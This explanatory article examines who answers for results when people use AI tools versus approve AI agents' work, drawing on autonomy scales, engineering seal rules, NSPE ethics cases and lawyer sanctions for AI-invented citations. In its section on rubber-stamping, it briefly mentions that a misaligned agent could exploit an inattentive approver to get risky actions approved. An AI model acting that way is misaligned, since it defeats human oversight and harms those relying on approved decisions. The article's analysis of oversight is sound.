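# AI-Assisted Human Work and Human-Supervised AI Work: Who Answers for the Result

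## Using AI as a tool and supervising an AI that does the work

AI-assisted work and supervised AI work are two ways of dividing a task between a person and an AI system. In AI-assisted work, the person chooses the method, makes the judgements and uses the AI's output as one input among others. For example, a lawyer asks a chatbot for the leading cases on a point, reads them and writes the argument. In supervised AI work, the AI system chooses the steps and produces or carries out the result, while a person sets limits, approves or monitors. Here the lawyer might tell a system to prepare the whole filing and look it over before it goes to court. Both can produce the same document signed by the same lawyer, but they differ in what the lawyer knew and could have changed. That difference matters if the document is wrong and someone has to answer for it.

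Researchers graded the division of labour between people and machines long before chatbots existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, and the car industry later defined its own levels of driving automation. Generative AI has made this division a question in office work too. *From Prompts to Context* (2026) distinguishes generative AI as a tool, which handles bounded subtasks under tight instructions, from generative AI as an autonomous agent, which does the planning once people have supplied goals and constraints. It also describes an intermediate "partner" that helps shape the work under human guidance.

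### The terms

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, plans its own steps and can act through other software, such as by searching a database, filling in a form or making a payment. There is no generally agreed definition. *Agentic AI* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, mentions around ten competing proposals in a single report by the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that the leading developers also stress different things. OpenAI's definition emphasises independence (systems that accomplish tasks on the user's behalf), while Anthropic's emphasises control (language models that direct their own processes and use of tools). The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy,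 and reserves the term "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents working over longer periods. Planning is the feature that matters when deciding who answers for the result, and a chatbot that summarises a report on request does none beyond the summary itself.

Accountability means having to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens described it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a professional body, a regulator or a line manager. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm or accept a penalty, is only one form of accountability. Accountability and liability can fall on different parties. If an environmental agency wrongly lets a factory pollute a river, the official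 who signed may have to explain the decision at a disciplinary hearing without paying anything, while the agency compensates the fishery downstream.

Sign-off is the act by which a named person adopts a piece of work as their own or lets it take effect. Examples include an engineer's seal and a click on "approve". A person can let work take effect without adopting it. Someone who signs a report they wrote vouches for its reasoning, but someone who clicks to release a payment may only be giving permission.

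Under the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses the system under its own authority for more than purely personal purposes. So a software company is the provider and a permit office that buys its product is the deployer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study from Queen Mary University of London, instead uses "deployer" only for the firm in between, which adapts a model to a particular trade, and "user" for the permit office.

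### Choosing the goal and choosing the method

Reed and colleagues distinguish between goal autonomy and solution autonomy, a distinction they take from earlier work by Erik Miehling and others. When a person hands work to an agent, only the person has goal autonomy, which means choosing what the work should achieve. The agent has solution autonomy, which means it decides how to reach the goal, changes its approach as new information comes in, recruits other AI systems as helpers and acts directly on outside systems.

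That division is less reassuring than it sounds, because a good deal of professional judgement lies in the method. An instruction to decide applications in line with the discharge rules sets a goal, but it leaves open questions of method, such as which measurements to trust, whether to ask the applicant for more, and whether a borderline case deserves a site visit. The answers can reverse the decision. Someone who does the work settles these questions along the way, often without noticing, while someone who has set only the goal may never learn that they came up.

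Reed and colleagues argue that an AI agent that makes decisions and carries them out creates a difficulty for the law, because regulation holds people responsible for what they control and such an agent breaks the link between responsibility and control. They find no change in responsibility when the AI only analyses and presents information and a human decides.

Employers have always answered for staff who choose their own methods, but Reed and colleagues think this is a poor model for agents, which are harder to predict than employees. An agent imitates causal reasoning, so it may mistake a correlation for a cause. It may also run risks that its user would never accept, and the user can't easily spot the difference. Knowing where junior colleagues tend to go wrong doesn't help a manager much in predicting an agent's mistakes. The comparison with staff still has some force, because employees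 surprise their employers too, and employers have usually responded by supervising them more closely. Whether a person can do the same with an agent depends on the role that the work leaves to that person.

### Five roles for the person

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five roles for the user, from most to least control: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to run without its user's involvement, and they treat it as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. Their example keeps the model, its tools and the request the same and varies only how the user and the agent divide the work. The user asks for help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

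An operator does the planning, such as deciding to read reports before turning to data, and also runs the searches and downloads the datasets. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when the operator clicks a button and completes lines of code. It carries out only what the operator has asked for or approved.

A person acting as a collaborator shares the planning with the agent. The agent drafts a plan and the person edits it directly, keeping the hypotheses and data analysis and leaving the reading to the agent. Both add to a shared document. If the agent starts inventing references, the person can immediately take over its part of the work.

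When the person acts as a consultant, the agent takes the lead. It plans and works over long stretches, asks the person which areas of the literature deserve more depth, and checks its references with them. The person can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to take over the work or edit it freely.

The agent contacts an approver when it meets a problem it cannot resolve alone or when an action needs permission. It shows its plan on the screen for information only. When preparing a report, the agent picks the datasets, asks for a password if it needs one, and asks the person to approve or reject a ready-made report format. At the consultant level, it might instead ask what the person wants from the report.

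An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other way of influencing the work.

Summaries of the scale disagree about who the consultant is. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) used the five roles in *The Mills Review* (2026), and two law firms then explained them to clients. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) says that at the consultant level "AI recommends and the human decides". HSF Kramer says the AI leads and the human gives guidance, which is correct. The paper by Feng and colleagues calls the level "User as a Consultant", and the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* also says the agent leads and consults the user for expertise and preferences.

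The confusion probably comes from an earlier scale, which Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023 and Lassiter and Bent set out alongside the newer one. The earlier scale's labels describe the AI, and its second level, "AI as a consultant", means a system that takes on a substantive role only when a human calls on it. "Consultant" therefore refers to a level where the human is in charge on the earlier scale, but the agent is in charge on the newer one. A company whose policy permits AI "at consultant level" hasn't specified whether the human or the agent does the planning.

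Operators do AI-assisted work, and so do collaborators as long as they actually edit the plan. The consultant is the first role that supervises AI work, and the approver and the observer are clear cases of it. Calling a product an "agent" doesn't show which kind of work a person is doing, since the operator in the example above uses exactly the same agent as the observer. Feng and colleagues recommend the operator's role for high-stakes expert work, where an absent user raises questions of accountability, and the approver's role for large numbers of lower-stakes decisions.

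### A permit office

A hypothetical public office issues permits to discharge treated wastewater into rivers. A factory applies, and its file contains a form, letters from neighbours and a 300-page engineering report. The report is flawed because the factory took all its water samples in winter, when the river runs high and dilutes whatever enters it. In August, the same discharge would break the legal limit.

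Suppose first that an environmental officer decides the application using an AI tool that summarises documents. The officer chooses what to summarise, reads the form and the letters in full, consults the report itself where a figure looks decisive, and writes the decision. The summary leaves out the sampling dates.

Now suppose the office has bought an agent. It goes through the incoming files, chooses which documents and rules to use, and drafts decisions on 200 applications a day. Each draft appears on the officer's screen with a paragraph of reasons and buttons to approve it or send it back. The draft on the factory's application grants the permit on the ground that all samples are within the limit.

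| | Officer decides with AI summaries | Officer approves an agent's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the method? | The officer | The agent, within instructions from the office and the provider |
| Who saw the evidence? | The officer, partly through summaries | No person; the agent processed the file and the officer saw the draft with its reasons |
| Who could have stopped the error? | The officer, by looking up the sampling dates | The officer in principle; more realistically the managers who set the daily volume and the staff who tested the agent |
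| Who signed? | The officer | The officer |

The approving officer has 2 minutes and 24 seconds per application in an eight-hour day without a break. According to Reed and colleagues, oversight is meaningful only when reviewers have visibility, expertise, authority and the practical capacity to act. This officer has the expertise to know that winter samples prove little, and the authority to send the draft back. But visibility is poor because nothing on the screen mentions winter, and at that pace the officer has no capacity to investigate.

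The office could sort the files. If 180 of the 200 were renewals for small, unchanged sites and took a minute each, the officer would have five hours for the other 20, or 15 minutes each. That would be an improvement, but 15 minutes is still not enough time for a 300-page report.

The agent's decisions may be no worse than the officer's. Software can go through every page of every report, while a tired officer skims. The renewals may well need only an approver. The problem is that no officer weighed the case in the office with the agent, yet the applicant, the neighbours and perhaps a judge will take the signature to mean that one did.

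The officer who uses the summaries also lacks full command of the evidence, because the software selects which facts the officer sees, and here it left out the one that mattered. But that officer knows that a longer document exists, has chosen to read a short version, and can go back to the original. If the permit fails, that officer can explain the choice, good or bad, whereas the approving officer can explain only why the draft looked plausible.

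### How assistance turns into supervision

The boundary between the two offices is hard to maintain because it depends on how the officer uses the output, which can change without anyone noticing. Suppose the summarising tool ends each summary with a suggested outcome. In January the officer checks every suggestion against the file, and the suggestions hold up. By March the officer opens one report in five. By June the officer opens none and copies the suggested outcome into the decision. The software and job titles haven't changed, but the tool now supplies both the evidence and the judgement, so the officer is supervising AI work, and doing it poorly.

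The tendency behind this is automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output without enough checking. The EU's AI Act uses the term. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, providers of high-risk AI systems must supply them in a form that lets overseers stay aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system safely. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The duties give overseers the means to check and stop a system, but an officer can still approve a case without reading the file.

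Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people who formally decide on an AI's advice will at some point just rubber-stamp it, and they leave it to the organisation to prevent this with training and procedures. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of the approver's role. They add that a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, could exploit an inattentive approver to get risky actions approved.

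Their scale does not detect the drift, however, because it grades the agent's design. In their proposed test, an agent attempts a set of tasks alone, then with a person giving approvals, then with a person offering advice, and so on until it reaches a pass mark. The result is the least human involvement the agent needs to succeed. The test does not measure how attentive a particular officer is at a given time, which is what matters for accountability.

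Anthropic studied how the habits of people using Claude Code, its programming agent, differ with experience. Users can approve the agent's actions one at a time or have them approved automatically. New users chose full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, as The Decoder reported in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among experienced users the share was over 40 percent, according to a summary of the study on a forum of CFA UK, a society of investment professionals. The same summary adds that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, so many of them had probably moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which in terms of the five roles is a move from approver towards observer. The comparison is only suggestive, since people who keep using an agent for hundreds of sessions may have trusted it more from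 the start. Programmers also find out fairly quickly when code does not run, while a permit officer might wait much longer to discover a mistake.

An approving officer can also move in the other direction, from supervising the AI to using it as a tool. An officer who picks ten drafts a day, opens the files and works out the decisions afresh is doing AI-assisted work on those ten. The office's records would not show this if they hold only the word "approved", a name and a time. To learn which arrangement it is running, the office would have to look at how long files stay open, how often officers consult the originals and how many drafts they send back. A return rate close to zero is ambiguous, because it could mean that the agent is excellent or that the officer is not paying attention. Planting a few drafts with known errors would help the office tell which.

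### Why the AI cannot be the one who answers

An AI cannot be ultimately responsible for a result, because nobody can sue it or discipline it. In English law it has no legal personality and so cannot be liable. The law firm Freshfields identifies this as the starting premise of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (2026).

The same holds outside the courts. For Bovens, accountability requires an actor who can explain its conduct and may face consequences. An inquiry can question a language model and get fluent answers, but Reed and colleagues warn that such explanations need not have any connection with the truth. Imposing consequences is the larger problem. If the inquiry orders the office to switch the agent off, the burden falls on the office and on the applicants, who wait longer.

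The Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that it had not discriminated, because no human had personally decided to do so. Reed and colleagues recount that the Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument on the grounds that an organisation that deploys a decision-making system and uses its output takes on responsibility for it.

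That leaves the officer, the managers, the office as deployer and the software company as provider. Reed and colleagues observe that nobody in such a chain has all the relevant information. A model's developer knows its weak points but cannot tell how customers will use it, and the customers may never hear of those weak points. In the permit office, the decision carries the name of the officer, who did not choose the agent, write its instructions or set the number of drafts per day.

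## Engineering: why reviewing a finished design is not enough

American engineering has long had a rule for the problem in the permit office, where the person who signs did not choose the method. When plans or a technical report are ready for a client or a building official, a licensed professional engineer marks them with a seal, a stamp or digital mark that identifies the engineer. According to an ethics opinion from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an engineer who seals documents attests to having prepared the work or had direct control or personal supervision of it. The engineer also attests to believing that the documents meet the usual standards of practice and are ready for the official who enforces the building code.

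An engineer can vouch for the quality of a finished design by studying it closely, but the seal also attests that the engineer directed the work, which later study cannot make true. State rules differ in emphasis. Under the New Jersey Administrative Code, a seal indicates "regular and effective supervision" of the people whose work materially affects the result. The New York State Education Department's *Professional Seals and Signatures* puts more weight on the document. There, the seal means that the engineer takes professional responsibility for the document and that, as far as the engineer knows, it is accurate and complies with the codes.

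An engineer answers personally to the state licensing board for sealed work, as NSPE explains in a guide to the stamp. The board is what Bovens calls the forum. On public safety, the engineer's authority overrides even the employer's.

### Responsible charge

Responsible charge is the rule that the person who seals a design must have directed the work throughout. NCEES, the national council of licensing boards from all US states and territories, publishes a template statute for its members to adopt. This *Model Law* (2023) defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of the work. NSPE's position statement *Responsible Charge* requires the engineer to take an active part "from conception to completion" and to make the engineering decisions, or supervise and direct the others who make them. Reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them, without involvement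 in the design process, does not meet this requirement.

NSPE's *Responsible Charge and Sealing Drawings*, an opinion from the society's Board of Ethical Review, applies the rule to a case without AI. A public agency decided how to repair each stretch of its underground utility lines and hired a firm to draw the plans. The firm's engineer was qualified to design such repairs, oversaw the drafting and reviewed the drawings. The agency then asked the engineer to seal them. The board concluded that sealing them would be unethical, because the engineer had made none of the design decisions and had never received the data on the condition of the lines.

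Nobody in that case alleged a mistake in the drawings. A drawing shows the chosen repair but leaves out most of the reasons for it. A reviewer can confirm that the plans show a new lining correctly, but they can't tell whether the pipe needed replacing instead without the condition data.

### Case 24-2: a report and a set of plans

NSPE's ethics board considered generative AI in case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, has two jobs for the same client. One is a report on a newly recognised contaminant, including an analysis of groundwater data from a site the engineer has observed for over a year. The other is to produce plans and specifications for changes to the groundwater infrastructure there. Engineer A is technically strong but a less confident writer, and relied on a supervisor, Engineer B, to review drafts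 until Engineer B retired.

For the report, Engineer A gives the client's information to an AI program and gets a first draft after a few refining prompts. The engineer checks key facts against journal articles, searches for phrases online in case the program has copied them, adjusts some wording, and seals the draft. For the plans, Engineer A uses an AI drafting tool that is new to the market and that the engineer has never used. The engineer gives the plans only a cursory review and makes a few changes to suit the site. Engineer A doesn't tell the client about either program.

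The client is satisfied with the report, though it reads as if two people wrote it. The plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local regulations require.

The ethics board found the report partly ethical and partly unethical. Engineer A was competent in the subject and had checked the text thoroughly, so the report remained under the engineer's direction and control. The faults lay elsewhere. Engineer A had put the client's private information into an open-source AI interface without permission, which the board considered tantamount to making it public, and had not documented the technical citations that the report needed. (The point about privacy depends on where the software runs. An open-source model on the firm's own computer need not send anything out.)

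The board held that using the drafting tool for the plans was not unethical in itself. It faulted Engineer A for sealing the plans and handing them over without having kept responsible charge of the tool and its output. The board treated this as a breach of both licensing law and NSPE's code, and added that technical work by AI needs at least as much scrutiny as work by people.

These two findings are hard to reconcile with the position statement, which the board quoted in the same opinion. Engineer A reviewed both the report and the plans only after a machine had drafted them. If review after preparation never suffices, the report should have failed for the same reason as the plans. The findings may differ because the engineer had watched the site for more than a year and applied that knowledge to the report. Summarising what is known about a chemical may also involve fewer engineering decisions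 than laying out a system. The board gave neither explanation and relied mainly on how thorough the checking had been.

The board's comparison of AI to an engineering intern has the same ambiguity. Someone who gives an intern a problem sets guidelines and constraints for the solution, then considers and challenges the result. The board wanted engineers to treat AI the same way, and to accept a design only once they understand it and are satisfied that it meets their own and the profession's standards. But it also said that the responsible engineer's review includes critical discussion, mentorship and professional development, and that AI cannot replicate these. An intern who has left out a safety feature may mention being unsure about the regulations, while drafting software may give no such warning.

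The opinion's discussion and formal conclusion differ on disclosure. In the discussion, the board reasoned that AI had "fundamentally shaped" both documents, so the duty to give credit for engineering work warranted telling the client. The board's answer is in its formal conclusion, where it found no professional or ethical obligation to disclose unless the contract requires it, but advised engineers to consider disclosing when AI plays a significant role.

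Derek Smith, who taught the NSPE course *Leading Engineers Through Change* (2026), blames the firm more than the software, because it had not replaced the reviewer it lost. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) similarly urges engineering companies to manage organisational capability as well as technology. Smith's criticism is fair, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Engineer A checked the report properly without Engineer B's help.

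### The earlier rulings

Case 24-2 relies on a ruling from about 35 years earlier, case 90-6, published as NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System*. In that case, the ethics board approved of one engineer sealing documents they had prepared with a computer-aided drafting and design (CADD) system, and of another sealing documents that other people had prepared with one under that engineer's direction and control. But the board worried that engineers might use the software as a "crutch or substitute for judgement", adopting a solution they did not fully understand because earlier ones had worked. It also named artificial intelligence as the next step.

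To reach that result, the board softened one of its earlier rulings. In case 86-2, the chief engineer of a large firm had sealed his staff's plans without checking them in detail, because there were too many projects and he trusted the people he had hired. He had helped to set the concept and the design requirements, and had answered technical questions as the work went on, but the board still found the sealing unethical. Its reasoning implied that an engineer had to carry out every task personally, and practitioners objected that hardly anyone worked that way. In 1990 the board agreed that it should not impose an "impossible standard" and accepted a seal on other people's plans if the engineer had checked and reviewed them "in some detail".

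So the chief engineer may rely on staff, but trust in them cannot replace the review. An engineer who approves an agent's designs because the last fifty were sound is relying on trust in much the same way, and has taken less part in the work than the chief engineer had. NSPE's position statement, which rules out review alone, dates from 2017 and was revised in 2019, so it is also more recent than the softened ruling.

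In NSPE's case 98-3, *Use Of CD-ROM For Highway Design*, a chemical engineer with no construction experience received an advertisement promising that a CD-ROM would make highway design a matter of pointing and clicking. The engineer ordered it and began offering construction design services. The ethics board called this unethical and compared it to using a diploma mill, because buying the disc amounted to certifying one's own competence. In case 24-2, the board drew on this ruling for the principle that technology must not replace engineering judgement, but it distinguished the chemical engineer from Engineer A, who knew the field but had failed to apply that knowledge to the plans.

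### State boards turn the rule into instructions

NSPE's ethics board interprets the society's own code, while state boards control licences. North Carolina's board gives practical instructions for exercising responsible charge in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The guidelines apply the same test whether AI assists with the work or produces the final product.

Under the guidelines, the engineer controls what goes into the model and uses only data that a licensee has verified. The engineer reviews both the work in progress and the final product, has authority to change or reject either, and must be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. Records of inputs, outputs, calculations and validation must support the claim of responsible charge. The engineer must also be able to reproduce the output without any AI program.

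That last requirement could be very demanding. If an agent compares 3,000 layouts and picks one, an engineer with ordinary analysis software can verify the chosen layout but could hardly repeat the search. The requirement is probably most sensibly read to mean that the engineer must be able to reach and defend the same engineering result by other means. Even read this way, it excludes anyone who could not have done the design.

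Texas asks for less. The state board's *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI as a software tool like any other. The board said engineers should review AI outputs for completeness, accuracy and consistency with accepted principles, and should not use AI on projects outside their established competence. It considered its existing rules adequate and did not mention work in progress or reproducing the result.

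### Whether an engineer can seal an agent's design

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to design a culvert, the structure that carries a stream under a road. The engineer supplies the flood records, the soil survey, the traffic loads and the budget. Overnight the agent chooses a concrete box over a round pipe, sizes it, selects a foundation, runs the calculations and produces the drawings. The engineer spends the next day questioning the result and repeating the main calculations.

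There is a good argument that this engineer may seal the drawings. The engineer set constraints beforehand and challenged the outcome, as the ethics board recommended in its comparison with an intern, and Case 90-6 does not require engineers to prepare drawings personally. The California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge* also supports this argument. Under that rule, the engineer "makes or reviews and approves" engineering decisions before they are implemented, and the test is whether the engineer could answer detailed questions from competent, licensed colleagues. After a day with the calculations, the culvert's engineer might well pass.

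On a stricter reading, the seal would be improper. No engineer took part while the agent was designing, since the constraints came before the design decisions and the questions came after. NSPE's position statement excludes that kind of review. The Washington Administrative Code's *Providing direct supervision* defines supervision as maintaining control over the decisions on which the findings and judgements rest, but the agent chose the box while the engineer was asleep. North Carolina expects direction throughout the work's development. Even California's rule excludes "goal setting" from responsible charge. That exclusion was meant for managers, but an engineer who gives an agent only a goal is in a similar position.

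Some states let an engineer seal finished work after reviewing it, depending on who did the work. The New Mexico and Alabama Administrative Codes allow this when the author is another licensed professional. Utah's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, also allows it for work by people exempt from licensing. Its list of whose work an engineer may seal does not include machines, so the culvert design would have to count as work that the engineer "personally prepared". This is easy to accept when the engineer operates the software step by step, but much harder when an agent has worked alone all night. According to the State of Oklahoma, unlicensed persons may not do engineering work there and have a licensee seal it afterwards. An agent may fall outside the wording of that ban, since a "person" in the NCEES model law is an individual or a firm, but it's hard to see why a board would treat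 software more leniently than an unlicensed human.

The stricter reading fits the wording of the rules better, while the ethics board's treatment of the report in case 24-2 supports the permissive one. Under either reading, it is not enough for an engineer to receive complete drawings and click "approve", because even the permissive one requires the engineer to understand the design and challenge it. Under the stricter reading, the engineer could still treat the agent's design as a proposal, go back to the choice between box and pipe using the soil survey, and redo the decisions. California already lets a successor take over another engineer's unfinished project on similar terms. Redoing everything would use up much of the time that the agent saved, so it would be quicker to have the agent stop at each major choice and wait for the engineer's decision.

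State boards and NSPE did not settle the matter in their 2026 statements. In January, Idaho's board sent its licensees an NCEES position statement on AI. The board noted in the accompanying letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), that Idaho had not adopted the statement into law or rule. In the statement, NCEES calls for independent checks of AI output and asks state boards to write more specific rules. It also wants licensees "overseeing and validating all critical processes", a phrase that both camps could cite. When NSPE advertised an October webinar, *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026), its AI working group was still collecting views on agentic AI from engineering firms, insurers, lawyers and academics and turning them into guidance.

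NSPE has separately proposed that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. This would extend professional duties to the people who build a design agent. For now, the engineer who seals the culvert design can lose their licence over it, but the agent's developers may not have one.

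## Law: the duty to check and the duty to supervise

A lawyer may sign a brief that someone else wrote, and partners routinely sign drafts by associates and paralegals. Court filings have no counterpart to the engineer's responsible charge. By signing, a lawyer certifies having made a reasonable inquiry before filing, which can be done after the draft is finished. Lawyers therefore have more room than engineers to adopt an agent's completed work.

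Lawyers also have a duty to supervise the people who help them. The bar associations that advise and regulate American lawyers have not settled whether an AI agent counts as one of those helpers. The question matters most for work that no lawyer signs, such as an agent's reply to someone looking for a lawyer.

### Signing a court filing

In US federal courts, the duty to check comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs or files a paper certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after further investigation. The lawyer must first have made an inquiry that was reasonable in the circumstances. A judge who finds a breach can penalise the lawyer and, except in unusual circumstances, must hold their firm jointly responsible. States have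 similar rules, such as section 128.7 of California's Code of Civil Procedure.

Lawyers also owe the court candour. Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a template that the states adapt, forbids lawyers to knowingly make false statements to a court and requires them to correct any they have made. The Washington State Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tools in Law Practice* (2025) describes a Colorado lawyer who broke both parts of this duty in 2023. The lawyer filed a motion without checking the citations an AI tool had supplied, then discovered that some were fictitious and did not tell the judge.

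In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against an airline, and it invented six judicial opinions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading the cases it cited. The judge imposed a single $5,000 penalty on both lawyers and their firm. LoDuca, who had not used ChatGPT, was in much the same position as the permit officer who approves an agent's drafts, except that he was trusting a colleague.

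Lawyers who draft their own briefs can still be sanctioned for errors that AI introduces. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), which Shu Firm's *California's SB 574* discusses, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for filing briefs with fabricated quotations. The lawyer had drafted the briefs, asked ChatGPT to improve the writing, and ran the result through other AI programs to look for errors, but did not read the final text before filing it. Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were invented. The work was AI-assisted until the last step, when the lawyer left the checking to software as well.

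Licensing authorities can go further than a fine. The California lawyer Sepideh Ardestani agreed to a 30-day suspension and probation over a federal filing from March 2025 that cited nonexistent cases, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised in Captain Compliance's *California Passes SB 574*. Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program* reported that another California lawyer, accused of using nonexistent citations drafted with AI, hoped to enter the State Bar's alternative discipline programme, but the judge refused and doubted that there could be any grounds for a referral. Ardestani's suspension applied to one person's licence, whereas the penalty in *Mata* applied to the author, the signer and the firm.

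Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented, which had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025. The database covers many countries and includes people who represented themselves, so it doesn't measure how often lawyers use such material. It also leaves out inventions that nobody noticed. In July 2026 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) referred to "a steady stream of cases" in which lawyers and judges had carelessly relied on faulty AI output.

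### A tool, an assistant or an outside service

The duty to supervise comes from Model Rule 5.3. A firm's managers must have measures in place that give reasonable assurance that non-lawyers' conduct is compatible with the lawyers' professional obligations. A lawyer who directly supervises a non-lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure the same. The lawyer is responsible for the non-lawyer's misconduct if the lawyer ordered or approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. The rule also covers outside help, such as an investigator or a company that stores documents.

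Suppose a law firm's AI agent answers an email from a prospective client at midnight and gives the wrong deadline for filing a claim. Nobody has signed or filed a court paper, so Rule 11 does not apply. The firm's duty depends on what kind of thing the agent is.

| | Tool | Assistant | Outside service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Competence | Supervision of the agent | Supervision of the company that supplies it |
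| What the lawyer has to do | Understand the software and check what it produces | Instruct the agent, follow its work and correct it | Vet the supplier, agree terms on confidentiality and monitor the service |
| What an inquiry would ask about the email | Why did the lawyer let this software answer unchecked? | Were the instructions and supervision reasonable? | Were the choice of supplier and the monitoring reasonable? |

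Treating the agent as an assistant rather than as software may help the lawyer, even though it sounds like the strictest option. A lawyer who has properly trained and supervised a paralegal can say that the paralegal's mistake was not the lawyer's own breach, but a lawyer who sends out a wrong deadline using software cannot attribute the mistake to anyone else. The choice matters much less for court filings, because the signer has to make a reasonable inquiry regardless of who or what produced the draft.

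The Washington State Bar Association says the duty of supervision requires lawyers to train the people who use AI tools and to evaluate suppliers' contracts and safeguards. One of its examples also involves the duty to check. Anne, a senior partner, introduces an AI research tool with only a brief email of instructions. Gabe, who works for her, puts the tool's arguments into a motion without reviewing them properly. Anne, busy with a trial, glances at the motion and files it, and the judge finds that the tool made up some of the cases. In its opinion, the association faults Anne for the poor training, the missing policy and her own cursory review. If an AI agent did Gabe's work instead, Anne would have no employee to train.

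Filevine, a legal software company, takes the opposite view in the National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026). It calls an agent a "digital associate" and applies the rules on supervising lawyers and non-lawyers directly to it. This makes some practical sense, since an agent that sends emails and updates files needs limits on what it does as well as a check on what it writes. But supervising staff works partly because they can remember a reprimand and want to keep their jobs. With an agent, a lawyer has to put the limits into the software instead.

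### Opinion 512 and the familiar tool

The American Bar Association (ABA) gave its first general guidance on generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), which covered tools that produce text on request. The opinion asked lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, and it let the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task. Lawyers could not rely on AI alone to advise clients, negotiate their claims or do other work that needs a lawyer's personal judgement. On supervision, the ABA told managers to set policies and train staff, and it extended its earlier outsourcing advice to cover AI suppliers.

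The opinion allows less independent checking when a tool is designed for legal work, particularly if the lawyer's past experience with it makes relying on it reasonable. For example, a lawyer summarising a large set of contracts might test the tool by comparing its summaries of a small subset with the originals, rather than reading every contract.

The weakness of this allowance is that small tests easily miss rare errors. If a tool misses an important clause in one contract out of a hundred, a test on 20 contracts will miss the problem about 82 percent of the time. In a set of 1,000, the lawyer would then rely on roughly ten bad summaries without knowing which ones. Relying on a small test may be acceptable in a routine review, where tired human readers also miss clauses, but it would be reckless for citations in a brief, where one invented case can bring a sanction.

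Experience with a tool also makes people less careful. The Washington State Bar Association describes Lola, a personal injury lawyer whose firm has trained and tested its AI tool. The tool is right most of the time, and Lola has become complacent about checking it. Opinion 512 treats experience like hers as a reason to check less. A supplier may also change the model after a lawyer has tested it, so the lawyer's experience may be with a different product.

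Filevine's article interprets Opinion 512 more strictly, to mean that lawyers cannot supervise a tool unless they can explain how it reached its output. The opinion actually requires a reasonable understanding, which is much easier to achieve. Hardly any lawyer could explain how a language model arrived at a particular sentence, and its developers often couldn't either.

ABA opinions are advisory, and each state regulates its own lawyers. A New York City Bar Association committee has called for a national framework within the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. Meanwhile, the states have written their own guidance on AI agents, and California's is among the most detailed.

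### California's guidance on agents

In August 2025 the California Supreme Court asked the State Bar of California, which regulates the state's lawyers, to consider guidance on agentic AI. The State Bar responded with *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which replaced a 2023 version. The guidance explains how existing professional duties apply and does not create new ones. Its examples of agents' work include revising pleadings over several rounds, preparing responses to the other side's requests for evidence, and handling the intake of new clients.

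Under the guidance, lawyers must not let an agent make substantive legal determinations, communicate legal advice, prepare and file pleadings or otherwise act as a client's representative "without meaningful lawyer supervision and review". The guidance doesn't define "meaningful", so it's unclear whether a two-minute review of a 40-page draft would be enough.

The rule for courts is firmer. A lawyer must review and approve every document before it goes to a court, and must not let AI systems file documents autonomously, communicate with the court or make representations on the lawyer's behalf. On the five-role scale, the lawyer must therefore be at least an approver. An observer who could only switch the system off would act too late, since a filing can do harm as soon as the court receives it.

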